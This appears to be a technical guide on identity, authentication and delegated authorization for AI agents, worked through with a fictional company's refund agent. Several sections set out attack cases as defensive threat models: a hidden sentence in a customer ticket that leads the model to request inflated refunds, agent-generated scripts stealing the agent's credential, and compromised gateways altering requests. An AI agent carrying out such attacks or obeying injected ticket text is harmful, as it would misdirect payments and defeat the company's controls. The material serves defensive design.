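Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of format to each deployment. X.509 is the sensible default for the refund agent because it has the most mature software support. Acme should use JWTs only for systems that accept nothing else. WITs are attractive for requests that pass through intermediaries, but few programming languages are likely to support them well at first.

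### Service mesh or full SPIRE

Acme may already run a service mesh, such as Istio, which is a simpler way to issue workload identities. The mesh routes each service's traffic through proxies that handle certificates and encryption. It typically derives the identity from the Kubernetes service account, so there are no registration entries to maintain. But any image running under the `refund-agent` account gets the refund agent's identity.

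*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for running AI agents on Kubernetes. Each agent has its own service account, and none uses the cluster's default account. Connections between components can use certificates from either a service mesh or SPIFFE, and the paper recommends SPIRE where identities must extend to other clusters or to services outside Kubernetes. The paper does not measure how well the design resists attacks, but separate accounts are worth having under either system because both usually rely on service accounts.

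A mesh is enough for Acme if everything runs in one cluster and only a few trusted people can deploy software under the refund agent's account. Full SPIRE takes more work to run, since it requires a server, a database and a SPIRE agent on each machine. That work is worthwhile if Acme wants to tie the identity to an image digest, or if some of its AI agents run outside the cluster. The two can also work together, because SPIRE can supply certificates to Envoy, a proxy that many meshes use.

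### Where the keys are kept

Kasselman and colleagues suggest protecting agents' private keys with hardware, such as a security chip that uses a key without releasing it. This is difficult in SPIRE because the SPIFFE Workload API delivers the private key for an X.509 SVID to the workload unencrypted, so the key is in the memory of both the SPIRE agent and the refund agent.

Hardware is more useful for protecting the server's signing key than for protecting workload keys. Someone who steals the refund agent's key can impersonate that agent for up to an hour, but someone who steals the signing key can issue certificates for any name in `acme.example`. Hardware also wouldn't stop a compromised refund agent from using its own key, because the agent can do that without copying it. SPIRE can keep the signing key in an external key-management service instead of on the server's disk, and Acme should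 set this up before it protects workload keys.

### Checks before issuance

Kasselman and colleagues use the term "posture assessment" for the checks made before a credential is issued. They don't require any particular check, and accept that a single check may be enough for a low-risk agent. The results can also affect which name the agent receives and how long the credential lasts.

The refund agent moves money, so the service account and image digest are a reasonable minimum to check. The digest shows that the image is the registered one, but not where it came from, and an administrator could register a tampered image by mistake. Teleport, which sells access-control software, lets customers require a valid signature on the image before its product issues an SVID. If only Acme's build system can sign images, the signature check will reject the tampered image.

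Acme could also check the machine. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes an experimental SPIRE plugin that works with Keylime, a tool that uses a security chip to check a machine's startup and running software. With the plugin, SPIRE issues identities on a machine only if the machine passes. This would help against a tampered operating system, but it would be risky to make every refund depend on an experimental plugin.

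### Code that the agent writes

Many AI agents write short programs and run them. Suppose a customer has returned parts of several orders, and the model writes a Python script to work out the refund. If the refund agent runs the script in its own container, the script has the same namespace, service account and image digest as the agent, so it can connect to the Workload API and receive the agent's SVID, including the private key. An attacker who influences the script through a malicious ticket could therefore steal the agent's identity.

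All the requests reaching the payments service would look like valid requests from `refund-agent`. Acme could detect the second process only by monitoring its own machine for connections to the socket.

Stricter selectors help only partly. SPIRE can check the hash of the program file that a process is running, but for a Python script that file is the Python interpreter. If the refund agent is also written in Python, its hash matches the script's. Running scripts under a different operating-system user and adding the user ID as a selector works better, although the scripts still share a container with the agent.

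The more reliable fix is to run generated code in a separate sandbox. In Podala Narasimha's design, each session gets a temporary sandbox in its own namespace, with no service-account token and usually no internet access. The sandbox is also more strongly isolated than an ordinary container, which shares the machine's operating-system kernel with other containers. Acme should keep the Workload API socket out of the sandbox too, so that the script can return a number to the refund agent but can't collect an SVID. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes this arrangement in a commercial product, where an isolated workload gets access to the socket only on request.

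### Prompts and models that selectors miss

The entry for the refund agent covers its image, but Acme might load the system prompt from a database so the support team can edit it without a new release. If an edit removed the refund limit, every selector would still match and SPIRE would keep renewing the SVID. Acme would probably discover the change from unusually large refunds.

Packaging the prompt and tool list inside the image fixes this part of the problem. Each edit then produces a new digest, which needs a new registration entry and can go through the same review as a code change. The support team can no longer make quick edits, but that is a reasonable trade-off for an agent that pays out money.

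Packaging doesn't help detect a change of model when another company hosts the model, because the image contains only the model's name and the address to call. Detecting a change would require evidence from the host, perhaps backed by its hardware.

Separating processes reduces the harm in both cases. Acme could move the payment step into a small conventional program with its own SPIFFE ID, and have the payments service accept refund requests only from that program. The refund agent would propose a refund, and the payment program would look up the order and reject any amount above the purchase price. A changed prompt or model could still produce bad proposals, but it couldn't remove the limit.

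### Laptops and rented agents

An agent on Alice's laptop has no cloud platform to confirm the machine's identity. SPIRE's fallback is a join token, a single-use secret that the server creates and someone enters when installing the SPIRE agent. By default it expires after ten minutes. It shows that the installer had the token, but provides little information about the laptop. If Acme issues laptops with a certificate or a suitably prepared security chip, SPIRE can use either one as better evidence of the laptop's identity.

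Telling programs apart is also difficult. On a laptop, SPIRE might identify the AI agent by its user ID, but every program Alice starts normally runs under the same ID, so a malicious download could request the AI agent's SVID. Acme could run the AI agent under a separate user account or in a virtual machine, so that its selectors differ from those of Alice's other programs. This protection fails if Alice, or malware running as Alice, can gain administrator rights.

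If Acme rents the agent from a vendor, it usually can't install a SPIRE agent on the vendor's machines. Segat notes that SPIRE's attestation assumes the SPIRE agent and the workload are on the same machine. The vendor could run its own SPIRE server and issue a name such as `spiffe://vendor.example/acme/refund-agent`, but Acme would then be relying on the vendor's checks. Without any workload identity, Acme would probably paste an API key into the vendor's settings page.

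Whether the agent runs on a laptop or at a vendor, Acme can keep the payments credential on its own servers. A small gateway program there would have an SVID from Acme's SPIRE server and would receive proposed refunds from the agent. Acme would still have to authenticate whoever calls the gateway, but a stolen laptop or a break-in at the vendor would expose only the ability to propose refunds, within whatever limits the gateway enforces.

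On some cloud platforms, Acme controls the software but can't install a SPIRE agent. SPIRE can instead place an SVID and its private key in Amazon's or Google's secret store for the program to read. The cloud's access rules then determine who gets the identity, and SPIRE no longer inspects the process.

### Keeping credentials from the model

The AIMS rule that the model must have no access to credentials covers both the agent's own credentials and those for its tools. Tool results go into the model's context, so complying means keeping credentials out of those results as well as out of the prompt. Suppose the refund agent has a tool for running shell commands. SPIRE has a command that fetches and prints a JWT-SVID, and if the model selects it, the token comes back as a tool result. The program then sends the token to the model's host, and perhaps to a log. An error message that includes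 a request's headers can leak a token in the same way, without any attacker.

A separate proxy prevents this by keeping credentials out of the program that talks to the model. The refund agent asks the proxy to refund 40 euros on a given order. The proxy adds the credential, calls the payments service and returns only the result. Podala Narasimha's design follows this pattern for actions on the cluster. Tool servers hold the credentials, and the agent can reach those servers only through a gateway.

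If the proxy runs in the same pod as the refund agent, both have the same namespace and service account, so a SPIRE registration entry with only those selectors would give the SVID to either one. Acme could instead register the proxy's container image and give only the proxy access to the socket. But the SVID would then depend on the proxy's image, so a modified refund agent could use the proxy unnoticed.

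SPIRE has two interfaces that let the proxy fetch an SVID on the refund agent's behalf. With the Delegated Identity API, the proxy can supply the refund agent's selectors itself, and the SPIRE agent accepts them without checking. With the newer SPIFFE Broker API, the proxy identifies a process or pod, and the SPIRE agent inspects it. This suits the refund agent better because the SVID still depends on the refund agent's image, and only the proxy receives the private key. However, SPIRE's support for the Broker API is still experimental, and its configuration may change.

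A vault, which stores secrets and releases them to approved programs, is useful when a service accepts only an API key. HashiCorp's *SPIFFE secrets engine* explains that a workload can log in to the company's Vault product with an SVID instead of a password. The proxy should do the logging in. If the refund agent fetches the API key itself, the key is back in a program whose tools the model controls, and a single tool result could expose it.

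The model can misuse a credential it can't see, because a simple proxy would attach it to a request for 400 euros just as it would to one for 40. The proxy therefore needs its own rules, such as checking the amount against the order's purchase price, in code that the model can't change. It should also refuse connections from the sandbox, because a generated script that can reach the proxy can spend Acme's money without obtaining a key.

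## Authenticating each call with mutual TLS and signed requests

Once the refund agent has an SVID, it can use mutual TLS to prove its identity once for a whole connection, or sign each request separately. Kasselman and colleagues allow both and note that many deployments combine them. Mutual TLS is simpler and has more mature software, but it identifies the agent to the service only if the connection runs directly between them.

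### A handshake with the order-lookup agent

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. On an ordinary website only the server presents a certificate, whereas mutual TLS also requires one from the client. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, specifies the current version. Suppose the refund agent connects to the order-lookup agent at `orders.acme.example`:

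1. The refund agent sends a random number and a temporary public key.
2. The order-lookup agent replies with its own random number and temporary public key. Both sides use the temporary keys to compute the same secret, which encrypts everything that follows.
3. The order-lookup agent asks for a client certificate and sends its own. It also uses its private key to sign a hash of all the messages so far.
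4. The refund agent checks the certificate and the signature.
5. The refund agent sends its certificate and signs a hash of the conversation in the same way.
6. The order-lookup agent checks both, and can then act on the refund agent's first request.

Each signature covers the new random numbers, so an attacker who recorded one couldn't use it in another handshake.

*Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026) requires the program on each side of a connection to have a list of the trust domains it accepts, with the public keys of each domain's signing authority. The program accepts a certificate for a name in `acme.example` only if it can be verified with one of the keys listed for `acme.example`. Without this rule, a partner company whose certificates Acme also accepts could issue a certificate in the refund agent's name.

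The programs must also check the rest of the name. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* warns that a valid certificate shows only that the other side belongs to the trust domain, even with proof of possession. If the refund agent accepted any Acme certificate, a compromised newsletter program could pose as the order-lookup agent and send false prices. The refund agent should therefore require the name `spiffe://acme.example/support/order-lookup`, and the order-lookup agent should check the caller's name against its list of permitted callers.

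If the refund agent connects by hostname, Salowey and Rosomakho require it to reject a certificate that lacks `orders.acme.example`, even if the SPIFFE ID is correct. SPIRE adds hostnames to a certificate only if the registration entry lists them, so such connections will fail if an administrator forgets to list the hostname.

After the handshake, each program has verified the other's name, and nobody in between can read or alter their messages. But TLS checks certificates only when a connection starts, so an agent that keeps a connection open overnight can still use it hours after its one-hour certificate expires. Acme should limit how long connections last.

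### Loss of identity at a gateway

Suppose Acme puts a gateway in front of its internal services to record requests and limit their rate. The gateway has to decrypt the requests to read them, so the refund agent's connection ends at the gateway, which then opens a second connection to the order-lookup agent.

The gateway has a copy of the refund agent's certificate but can't use it on the second connection, because that handshake needs a new signature from the refund agent's private key, which the gateway doesn't have. The gateway presents its own certificate instead, so the order-lookup agent sees a caller named something like `spiffe://acme.example/infra/gateway`. Every program behind the gateway looks the same to the order-lookup agent, so it can't permit some and refuse others, and its logs attribute all their requests to the gateway.

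A load balancer that forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it avoids the problem, but it can't inspect requests. So the gateway usually writes the caller's name into an HTTP header, a labelled line at the top of a web request. Any program can write one, so Salowey and Rosomakho forbid services from relying on the header unless another mechanism protects it. At a minimum, the order-lookup agent should accept the header only on a connection authenticated as the gateway, and the gateway should delete any copy that arrives from outside.

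Even then, a compromised gateway can claim to be any agent. Acme might accept that risk for order lookups on its own network, but the gateway's claim is a poor basis for paying refunds. The refund agent has to sign the request itself so that the service can verify the agent's identity without relying on the gateway's claim.

### Proof tokens

In the first WIMSE method, the agent sends its Workload Identity Token together with a proof token, which it signs for the individual request with the private key that matches the identity token. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, define the proof's contents. For a refund request at 11:30 on 5 December 2026, they might be:

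```
{
  "aud": "https://api.payments.example/refunds",
  "exp": 1796470260,
  "jti": "q8Zt0mVYxN3kR5uLw2Hc7A",
  "wth": "<hash of the identity token>",
  "oth": {
    "x-access-token": "<hash of Alice's access token>"
  }
}
```

`aud` is the address the request is for, so the proof can't be reused at another service. The proof expires after one minute (`exp`), and `jti` is a random identifier that lets the payments service recognise a second use. `wth` ties the proof to one identity token.

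The `oth` claim does the same for other tokens in the request, here the OAuth access token that identifies Alice. If a gateway replaced Alice's token with that of an employee with a higher refund limit, the hash would no longer match. The payments service must also ignore any access token that the proof doesn't cover.

The access token is in an unusual place because Campbell and Schwenkschuster moved the proof token into the HTTP `Authorization` header in August 2026. Access tokens normally travel in that header, which can hold only one credential. The change was meant to stop services from accepting a bearer token as a weaker substitute for the proof. The July version of AIMS still describes the old arrangement, in which the proof had its own header. Under the new one, the payments company would have to define another header for the access token, such as the `x-access-token` in the example,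 and most OAuth software wouldn't look for it there.

A more serious weakness is that the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount. A malicious gateway could change 40 euros to 400 and forward the request with a valid proof. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against an actively malicious intermediary. Their method lets companies add claims in closed environments, so Acme could add a hash of the body. This would help only if the recipient checked the hash, and recipients must ignore claims they don't understand.

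### HTTP Message Signatures

The second WIMSE method does cover the request body. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) applies an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. The refund agent signs the method (such as GET or POST), the path and query of the address, the identity token and a hash of the body. If a gateway changes 40 to 400, the hash no longer matches and the payments service rejects the request. The April version of the draft also requires the signature to cover any `Authorization` header, so the access token can stay in its usual place.

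A signed field called `wimse-aud` names the intended recipient. The signature doesn't cover the hostname, because gateways often rewrite it. The recipient compares `wimse-aud` character by character with a list in its own configuration, so an extra slash at the end makes a genuine request fail. The signature also contains an expiry time, usually minutes away, and a nonce, a random value for detecting repeated requests.

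This method can also protect replies, which is useful for AI agents because a tool's reply goes into the model's context. Suppose the gateway inserted "the customer is owed 400 euros" into the order-lookup agent's reply. If the refund agent had explicitly required a signed reply, it would detect the change before the model saw it. Without that requirement, the gateway could remove the signature and leave an ordinary-looking reply. Signing is impractical for replies that arrive piece by piece, as a language model's output often does. A signed reply can still contain malicious text that the order-lookup agent found in its own database.

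Salowey and Sheffer concede that proof tokens are simpler for software that already handles JWTs and easier to adapt to protocols other than HTTP. Protecting the amount of a refund is worth the extra complexity.

### DPoP and certificate-bound access tokens

The payments company may support neither WIMSE method, but OAuth has its own ways to tie an access token to a key. One is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 standard that was the model for WIMSE's proof token. When the refund agent requests an access token, it shows that it holds a private key, and the authorization server puts a hash of the matching public key into the token. With each later request, the agent signs a proof containing the request's HTTP method and URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.

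DPoP shows that the sender holds the same key as the program that obtained the token. The payments service gets the agent's name from the token's `client_id`, so it relies on the authorization server to have authenticated the agent properly. Like a WIMSE proof token, a DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body.

An intruder who briefly controls the agent could also sign proofs with future dates and save them for later use. A DPoP server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server issues. NIST recommends methods like DPoP because they block many kinds of token theft for both people and programs.

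Certificate-bound access tokens, an OAuth standard from 2020, use mutual TLS instead of a separate proof. The authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the access token, and the payments service compares it with the certificate on the current connection. This works well with SVIDs, except that the hash covers the whole certificate, so the agent needs a new access token each time SPIRE replaces the certificate, which by default is every 30 minutes. If a gateway at the payments company terminates the TLS connection, the gateway must make the comparison, and the company's other systems may then treat the token as an ordinary bearer token.

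With all of these methods, a stolen identity or access token is useless without the private key, provided the service enforces the check. An attacker who captures a complete request, for example from a log that records full requests, may still be able to replay it.

| Method | What the agent signs | What limits reuse | What an attacker can do with a captured request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMSE proof token | Address, hashes of the tokens | Audience, expiry, unique identifier | Send a different body to the same address until the proof expires |
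| HTTP Message Signatures | Method, path, query, body hash, identity token | Audience, expiry, nonce | Repeat the same request until the signature expires |
| DPoP | Method, address, time, hash of the access token | Short acceptance period, unique identifier, optional server value | Send a different body to the same address while the service accepts the proof |
| Certificate-bound token | The TLS handshake | Certificate hash in the token, new handshake for each connection | Nothing at a service that checks the certificate |

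A service that remembers identifiers and nonces can reject the repeats in the first three rows. A malicious gateway can still alter a request that relies on a proof token or DPoP, because the gateway handles the request before the service has seen its identifier.

### Choosing a method

Acme can choose a method for each call by working through these questions in order:

1. Will the message wait in a queue? If so, use mutual TLS between the agent and the queue, and have the program that takes the message off the queue make a newly authenticated call.
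2. Does anything between the agent and the service decrypt the traffic? If not, and the service accepts Acme's certificates, use mutual TLS. Add certificate-bound tokens if the call needs OAuth.
3. If something does decrypt the traffic, can the service check WIMSE signatures? Use HTTP Message Signatures if it can, or proof tokens if Acme trusts the intermediary not to alter requests.
4. If the service accepts neither certificates nor WIMSE signatures, does it support DPoP? If it doesn't, a bearer token that lasts a few minutes and works at only one service is the least bad option.

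Queues are the first concern because signed requests expire quickly. If the payments service is down overnight, a proof that the refund agent signed in the evening will have expired by morning. Campbell and Schwenkschuster leave detailed rules for queues to future specifications, and Salowey and Sheffer exclude long-running batch work. If the queue worker authenticates a new call, the payments service identifies the worker as the caller, so Acme has to rely on the queue's record of which agent submitted the refund.

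Software support will determine many of these choices. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* lists certificate implementations that are widely used or in production, while implementations of the identity token range from research to beta. Acme can use mutual TLS for order lookups now. It is more realistic to ask the payments service to support DPoP or certificate-bound tokens than either WIMSE method.

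### Common failures and their signs

Most failures come from checks that a service skips, so ordinary requests continue to work and nobody notices. Acme can find them by sending requests that ought to fail, and by looking for these signs in its logs:

| Failure | What an attacker can do | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The service trusts an identity header from any sender | Write the refund agent's name into a header and call the service directly | Requests in the service's log that are missing from the gateway's log |
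| The service doesn't check the audience | Take a proof meant for one service and use it at another | The service accepts a test proof addressed elsewhere |
| The service doesn't remember used identifiers | Repeat a captured refund request before it expires | The same `jti` or nonce appears twice |
| The service accepts any certificate from `acme.example` | Use a less important program to call it | The newsletter program's certificate works in a test |
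| The service still accepts old bearer tokens | Use a stolen one without any proof | Successful calls from the refund agent that have no proof |

An audience check can fail if the service works out its own address from the request's `Host` header, because an attacker can set that header to match the stolen proof. Campbell and Schwenkschuster therefore require the service to take its accepted addresses from trusted configuration. They also forbid logging complete proofs by default, so Acme should log the identifier, audience and caller's name instead.

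Replay is harder to prevent when a service runs on several servers. If each server remembers only the identifiers it has seen, an attacker can send a copy of the request to a different server. Neither WIMSE method requires the servers to share a list. For refunds, the better protection is a refund number that the payments service will pay only once. This also prevents a double payment if the refund agent gets no reply and innocently tries again for the same 40 euros, which replay checks miss because the agent signs a new request.

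### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a person or program with access to the private key signed the request. If a proxy holds the key, as it should, this includes any program that can get the proxy to sign.

The signature doesn't show why the model made the request. If the hidden sentence in the ticket leads the model to ask for 400 euros instead of 40, HTTP Message Signatures protect the wrong amount from alteration equally well.

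## Getting authority to act, alone or on behalf of a user

The refund agent can now prove its identity, but it also needs permission to pay the refund. It can have its own permissions, as an employee would, or it can use some of Alice's for one task.

The agent's own authority suits work that no employee has just requested, such as nightly retries of failed refunds. For Alice's ticket, the agent should use Alice's authority. If it used its own, it would need permission to make every refund that any employee might ask for. Alice, whose limit is 100 euros, could then get a 300-euro refund by asking for it, unless the agent enforced her limit itself. Relying on the agent to do that is risky because customers can influence its model.

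Suppose Acme runs its own authorization server at `auth.acme.example` and has moved the payment step into a separate program. The agent then needs a token that this program accepts. Getting a token from another company's authorization server takes more steps.

### The agent's own authority

For its nightly work, the agent uses OAuth's client credentials grant. It asks the authorization server for a token and proves its identity, and no user takes part. The request looks like this, with line breaks added and web encoding removed:

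```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.acme.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials
&client_id=spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent
&scope=refunds:retry
```

The agent sends the request over mutual TLS using its X.509 SVID, so the request contains no password. The IETF draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann et al., 2026) sets out the checks. The authorization server verifies the certificate with the public keys of Acme's trust domain, then confirms that the SPIFFE ID matches both the `client_id` and a client that Acme has registered.

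The agent can send a JWT-SVID instead, but the draft requires the authorization server to be its only audience, so that no other recipient can use it to get access tokens.

An administrator has to configure the source of the trust domain's keys in advance, because the server can't determine it from an SVID. The draft also lets a company register a name ending in `/*`, which covers every program under that path. Acme should register the exact name for an agent that moves money. Software support is at an early stage. Jans, an open-source authorization server, accepts X.509 and JWT SVIDs but leaves the feature off by default because the draft may change.

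In the resulting token, `sub` and `client_id` both identify the refund agent. Alice doesn't appear in it.

### Alice's approval in a browser

To borrow Alice's authority, the agent can use the authorization code grant, which is the procedure behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, with its client ID and the scopes it wants.
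2. Alice signs in and sees that the refund agent is asking to create refunds. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a login method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
3. She approves, and the server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent sends the code to the server over a separate connection and authenticates with its SVID.
5. The server checks both and returns an access token.

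Alice proves her identity in step 2 and the agent proves its own in step 4. Somebody who steals the code from her browser can't redeem it without the agent's private key.

This works well when Alice first connects the agent to her account, but repeating it for every ticket would be tedious. She has already signed in to Acme's support application, so the application can send the agent a token that represents her.

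### Token exchange

The support application's token has the refund agent as its audience, so the payment program should reject it. The agent needs a new token for the payment program. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard way to get one:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<Alice's token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
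&actor_token=<the refund agent's JWT-SVID>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&audience=refund-payments
&scope=refunds:create
```

| Field | Meaning | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` (required) | Represents the party whose authority the agent wants to use | Alice's token from the support application |
| `actor_token` (optional) | Represents the party that will act | The refund agent's JWT-SVID |
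| `audience` (optional) | The service that will receive the new token | Acme's payment program |
| `scope` (optional) | The permissions that the agent wants | `refunds:create` |

The agent should also authenticate as an OAuth client, again with its SVID. If the server skipped this check, anyone who stole Alice's token could trade it for tokens that work elsewhere.

The server must then decide whether this agent may act for Alice. Her token can include a claim that helps with this:

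```
"may_act": { "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent" }
```

`may_act` identifies who may act for Alice, but it doesn't limit what they may do. A server can also use its own rules, such as allowing the refund agent to act for anyone in customer support.

The agent should request a separate token for each service. If it requested one token with `orders:read` and `refunds:create` for both the order-lookup agent and the payment program, it would be asking for both permissions at both services. If that were a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, the order-lookup agent could use it to pay refunds.

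An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Acme suspends Alice's account a minute later, the agent's token normally still works until it expires. In one example by Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts 60 seconds, which would be long enough for a single refund.

### Impersonation and delegation

If the agent leaves out the actor token, Jones and colleagues treat the request as one for impersonation. The new token identifies only Alice:

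```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "refund-payments",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796470500
}
```

With this token, the payment program's log will attribute the refund to Alice. If the agent includes the actor token, the server can issue a delegation token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "refund-payments",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
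    "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent"
  },
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796470500
}
```

`sub` is still Alice because the refund is made under her authority, and `act` identifies the agent using that authority. When one agent passes a task to another, `act` can also identify the earlier agents. The server's configuration determines whether it adds `act`, so Acme should inspect a real token before relying on `act`.

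Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) argues against impersonation because an attacker who compromises the agent can do everything the user's token allows. That is a good reason not to give the agent Alice's own unrestricted token. But an impersonation token can be just as narrow as a delegation token, and the two above permit the same refunds for the same length of time. The advantage of delegation is that the payment program can recognise the agent, so it can log the agent's actions separately from Alice's and give the agent a lower refund limit than hers.

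Many real tokens fall between these two examples because they have no `act` claim but identify the agent in `client_id`, as AIMS requires. McGuinness (2026) objects in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that `client_id` identifies only a registration, which several agents may share. The refund agent has its own registration, so `client_id` is enough to identify it. If Acme later runs many agents under one registration, its tokens will also need `act`.

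### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

A company that manages its logins with Microsoft Entra ID will probably use a different procedure for the same purpose. In the on-behalf-of flow that Microsoft documents, the support application again sends the agent a token for Alice. The agent passes this token to Entra, authenticates itself and receives a token for the payment program. The steps resemble token exchange, but the fields are different:

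| | Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow |
|---|---|---|
| Grant type | `token-exchange` | `jwt-bearer`, with `requested_token_use` set to `on_behalf_of` |
| Alice's token | `subject_token` | `assertion` |
| Evidence of the agent's identity | `actor_token`, and usually client authentication | Client authentication only |
| Target service | `audience` or `resource` | Part of `scope` |
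| Agent's name in a delegation token | `act` | `azp` or `appid` |
| Whose authority the agent can use | Any party the server accepts | Users only |

The tokens Microsoft describes for agents identify both the user, in `oid`, and the agent, in `azp` or `appid`. A value of 11 in the `xms_act_fct` claim marks the actor as an agent. This is therefore delegation, but a payment program that looked only for `act` would miss the agent. Because the flow works only for users, the nightly retries would still need the client credentials grant. The payment program can tell the two cases apart by the `idtyp` claim, which is `user` for Alice's refund and `app` for the agent's own work.

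Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes an extra step for AI agents. Each agent identity belongs to a "blueprint", a parent application that holds the credential. The blueprint first gets a token for the agent, and the agent then presents this token with Alice's. Entra checks that Alice's token was meant for the blueprint and that the agent belongs to it.

These agent identities can't show Alice a consent page, so an administrator approves permissions on the blueprint in advance, and the agents under it inherit them. This spares Alice the prompts, but a permission added for one agent can reach all the others, so Acme should give agents that move money a separate blueprint.

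Entra can still require Alice to take part. If the payment program's access policy requires a second login factor, Entra returns an error. The agent has to pass that error back to the support application so that Alice can respond, and the refund is delayed if she is away.

### What Alice and the agent may both do

Once the payment program can identify Alice and the agent, it can allow only what both of them may do. Red Hat calls this permission intersection. At Acme it might produce these results:

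| Action | Alice | Refund agent | Refund agent acting for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a refund | Up to 100 euros | Up to 50 euros | Up to 50 euros |
| Change a customer's address | Yes | No | No |
| Retry all failed refunds | No | Yes | No |

The third row prevents the agent from using all of Alice's permissions just because it is working for her. The last row prevents Alice from using the agent to do something she couldn't do herself.

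The authorization server can enforce part of this table by refusing any scope that Alice or the agent lacks. But a request for the `refunds:create` scope contains no amount, so the payment program has to check the 50-euro limit when the refund request arrives.

Red Hat built a demonstration of this design with Kagenti, an open-source project for running agents on Kubernetes. In the demonstration, a user named Bob belongs to the finance and administration departments and can open three of five documents. When he delegates to an agent that may read finance and engineering documents, the agent can open only two for him, a finance report and a document that is open to everyone. Another agent may read documents from every department, but it can't open HR documents for Bob because he can't open them himself.

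The agents in the demonstration contain no authorization code. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) explains that a proxy in front of the service that runs them intercepts each request and performs the token exchange. A separate policy engine lists what each agent may do, and a new agent can do nothing until somebody adds it to that list. Administrators can also narrow an agent's permissions without redeploying it. For services that don't support these tokens, Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that converts the shared permissions into short-lived credentials for each service.

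Acme would need to change two parts of the design. The policy engine refuses any request without a user, which would block the nightly retries. The demonstration's tokens put the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, although Red Hat cites the token exchange standard, which does the opposite. A payment program that followed the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent. It might then log the wrong actor, or apply Alice's limit to the agent and the agent's limit to Alice.

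Intersection would stop the hidden request for 400 euros in the customer's ticket, but not one for 49 euros, because Alice and the agent are both allowed to refund that much.

### Scopes chosen before the steps are known

The agent has to request scopes before it knows exactly what it will do. When it starts on the ticket, it might only need to look up an order and pay a refund. If the lookup shows that the parcel went to an old address, it might also need to correct the address and send a replacement.

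Acme could avoid interruptions by granting every scope at the start. Microsoft's `.default` scope makes this easy, since it requests consent for all the permissions configured for an application. But the agent could then change addresses while working on tickets that only need a refund, and an attacker could exploit this with a malicious ticket.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes a narrower request. Each tool publishes the scopes it requires. The agent plans its steps, combines the scopes they need, removes duplicates and asks the user for approval once per authorization server. According to the draft, which expired in August 2026, the user sees fewer prompts and the task is less likely to fail halfway for lack of a permission.

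Jia and Peng also identify two risks. The first is that an agent keeps the permission for its first step while it carries out the later ones. They suggest exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step, but this helps only if the agent also discards or revokes the old token, because an exchange doesn't cancel it. The second risk is that users may approve a long list of scopes without understanding it, so Jia and Peng suggest grouping scopes by step on the consent page.

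A more basic difficulty is when to make the plan. If the model plans after reading the ticket, a sentence hidden in the ticket can add steps, but a plan made before reading it will often be wrong.

AIMS leaves the planning method open. South suggests having AI translate the user's instruction into a formal policy, which ordinary software would then enforce consistently. But Alice would have approved her own instruction and not the translation, so she might never notice a mistake in it.

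Acme can turn a refund request into a permission without AI. Alice can select the order and enter 40 euros in a form, and ordinary code can create the permission from those values before the model receives the ticket. This wouldn't work for a general assistant asked to "sort out my inbox", because no form could list the right actions in advance. The gap in AIMS is therefore manageable for narrow, repetitive tasks but serious for open-ended ones.

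### Permission for one refund

A scope is a poor way to express Alice's form, because Acme would need a new scope for every order and amount. Rich Authorization Requests are an OAuth extension for such cases. IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026) describes them as a way for clients to request limited authorization with structured details. For the refund, the details could be:

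```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "acme_refund",
    "order": "58213",
    "amount": "40.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
]
```

The authorization server puts these details in the access token, and the payment program compares them with the refund request. It would reject a refund of 49 or 400 euros, or a refund of 40 euros for a different order.

The support application should request these values when Alice submits her form, so that the agent receives a token that already contains them. If the agent supplied them itself, the hidden sentence could change them too. Acme must also configure its authorization server to refuse an exchange that would raise the amount, because the token exchange standard leaves such rules to each server.

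This takes more work than using scopes. Acme has to define what an `acme_refund` contains, and both the authorization server and the payment program need code to check it. Other services would need their own types for bookings, file changes or messages. The effort is easiest to justify for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

### Approval on Alice's phone

Sometimes an agent finds out which permission it needs only during the task. The order lookup might show that the customer is owed 70 euros, which is within Alice's limit but above the agent's. The agent could then ask Alice to approve this specific refund, which is called step-up authorization.

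Kasselman and colleagues suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol. The agent asks the authorization server for approval, and the server sends a notification to Alice's phone. The agent can work on other tickets while it waits. It can check periodically for her answer, or the server can either notify the agent that the result is ready or send it the result directly. If Alice approves, the agent gets a token for the larger refund.

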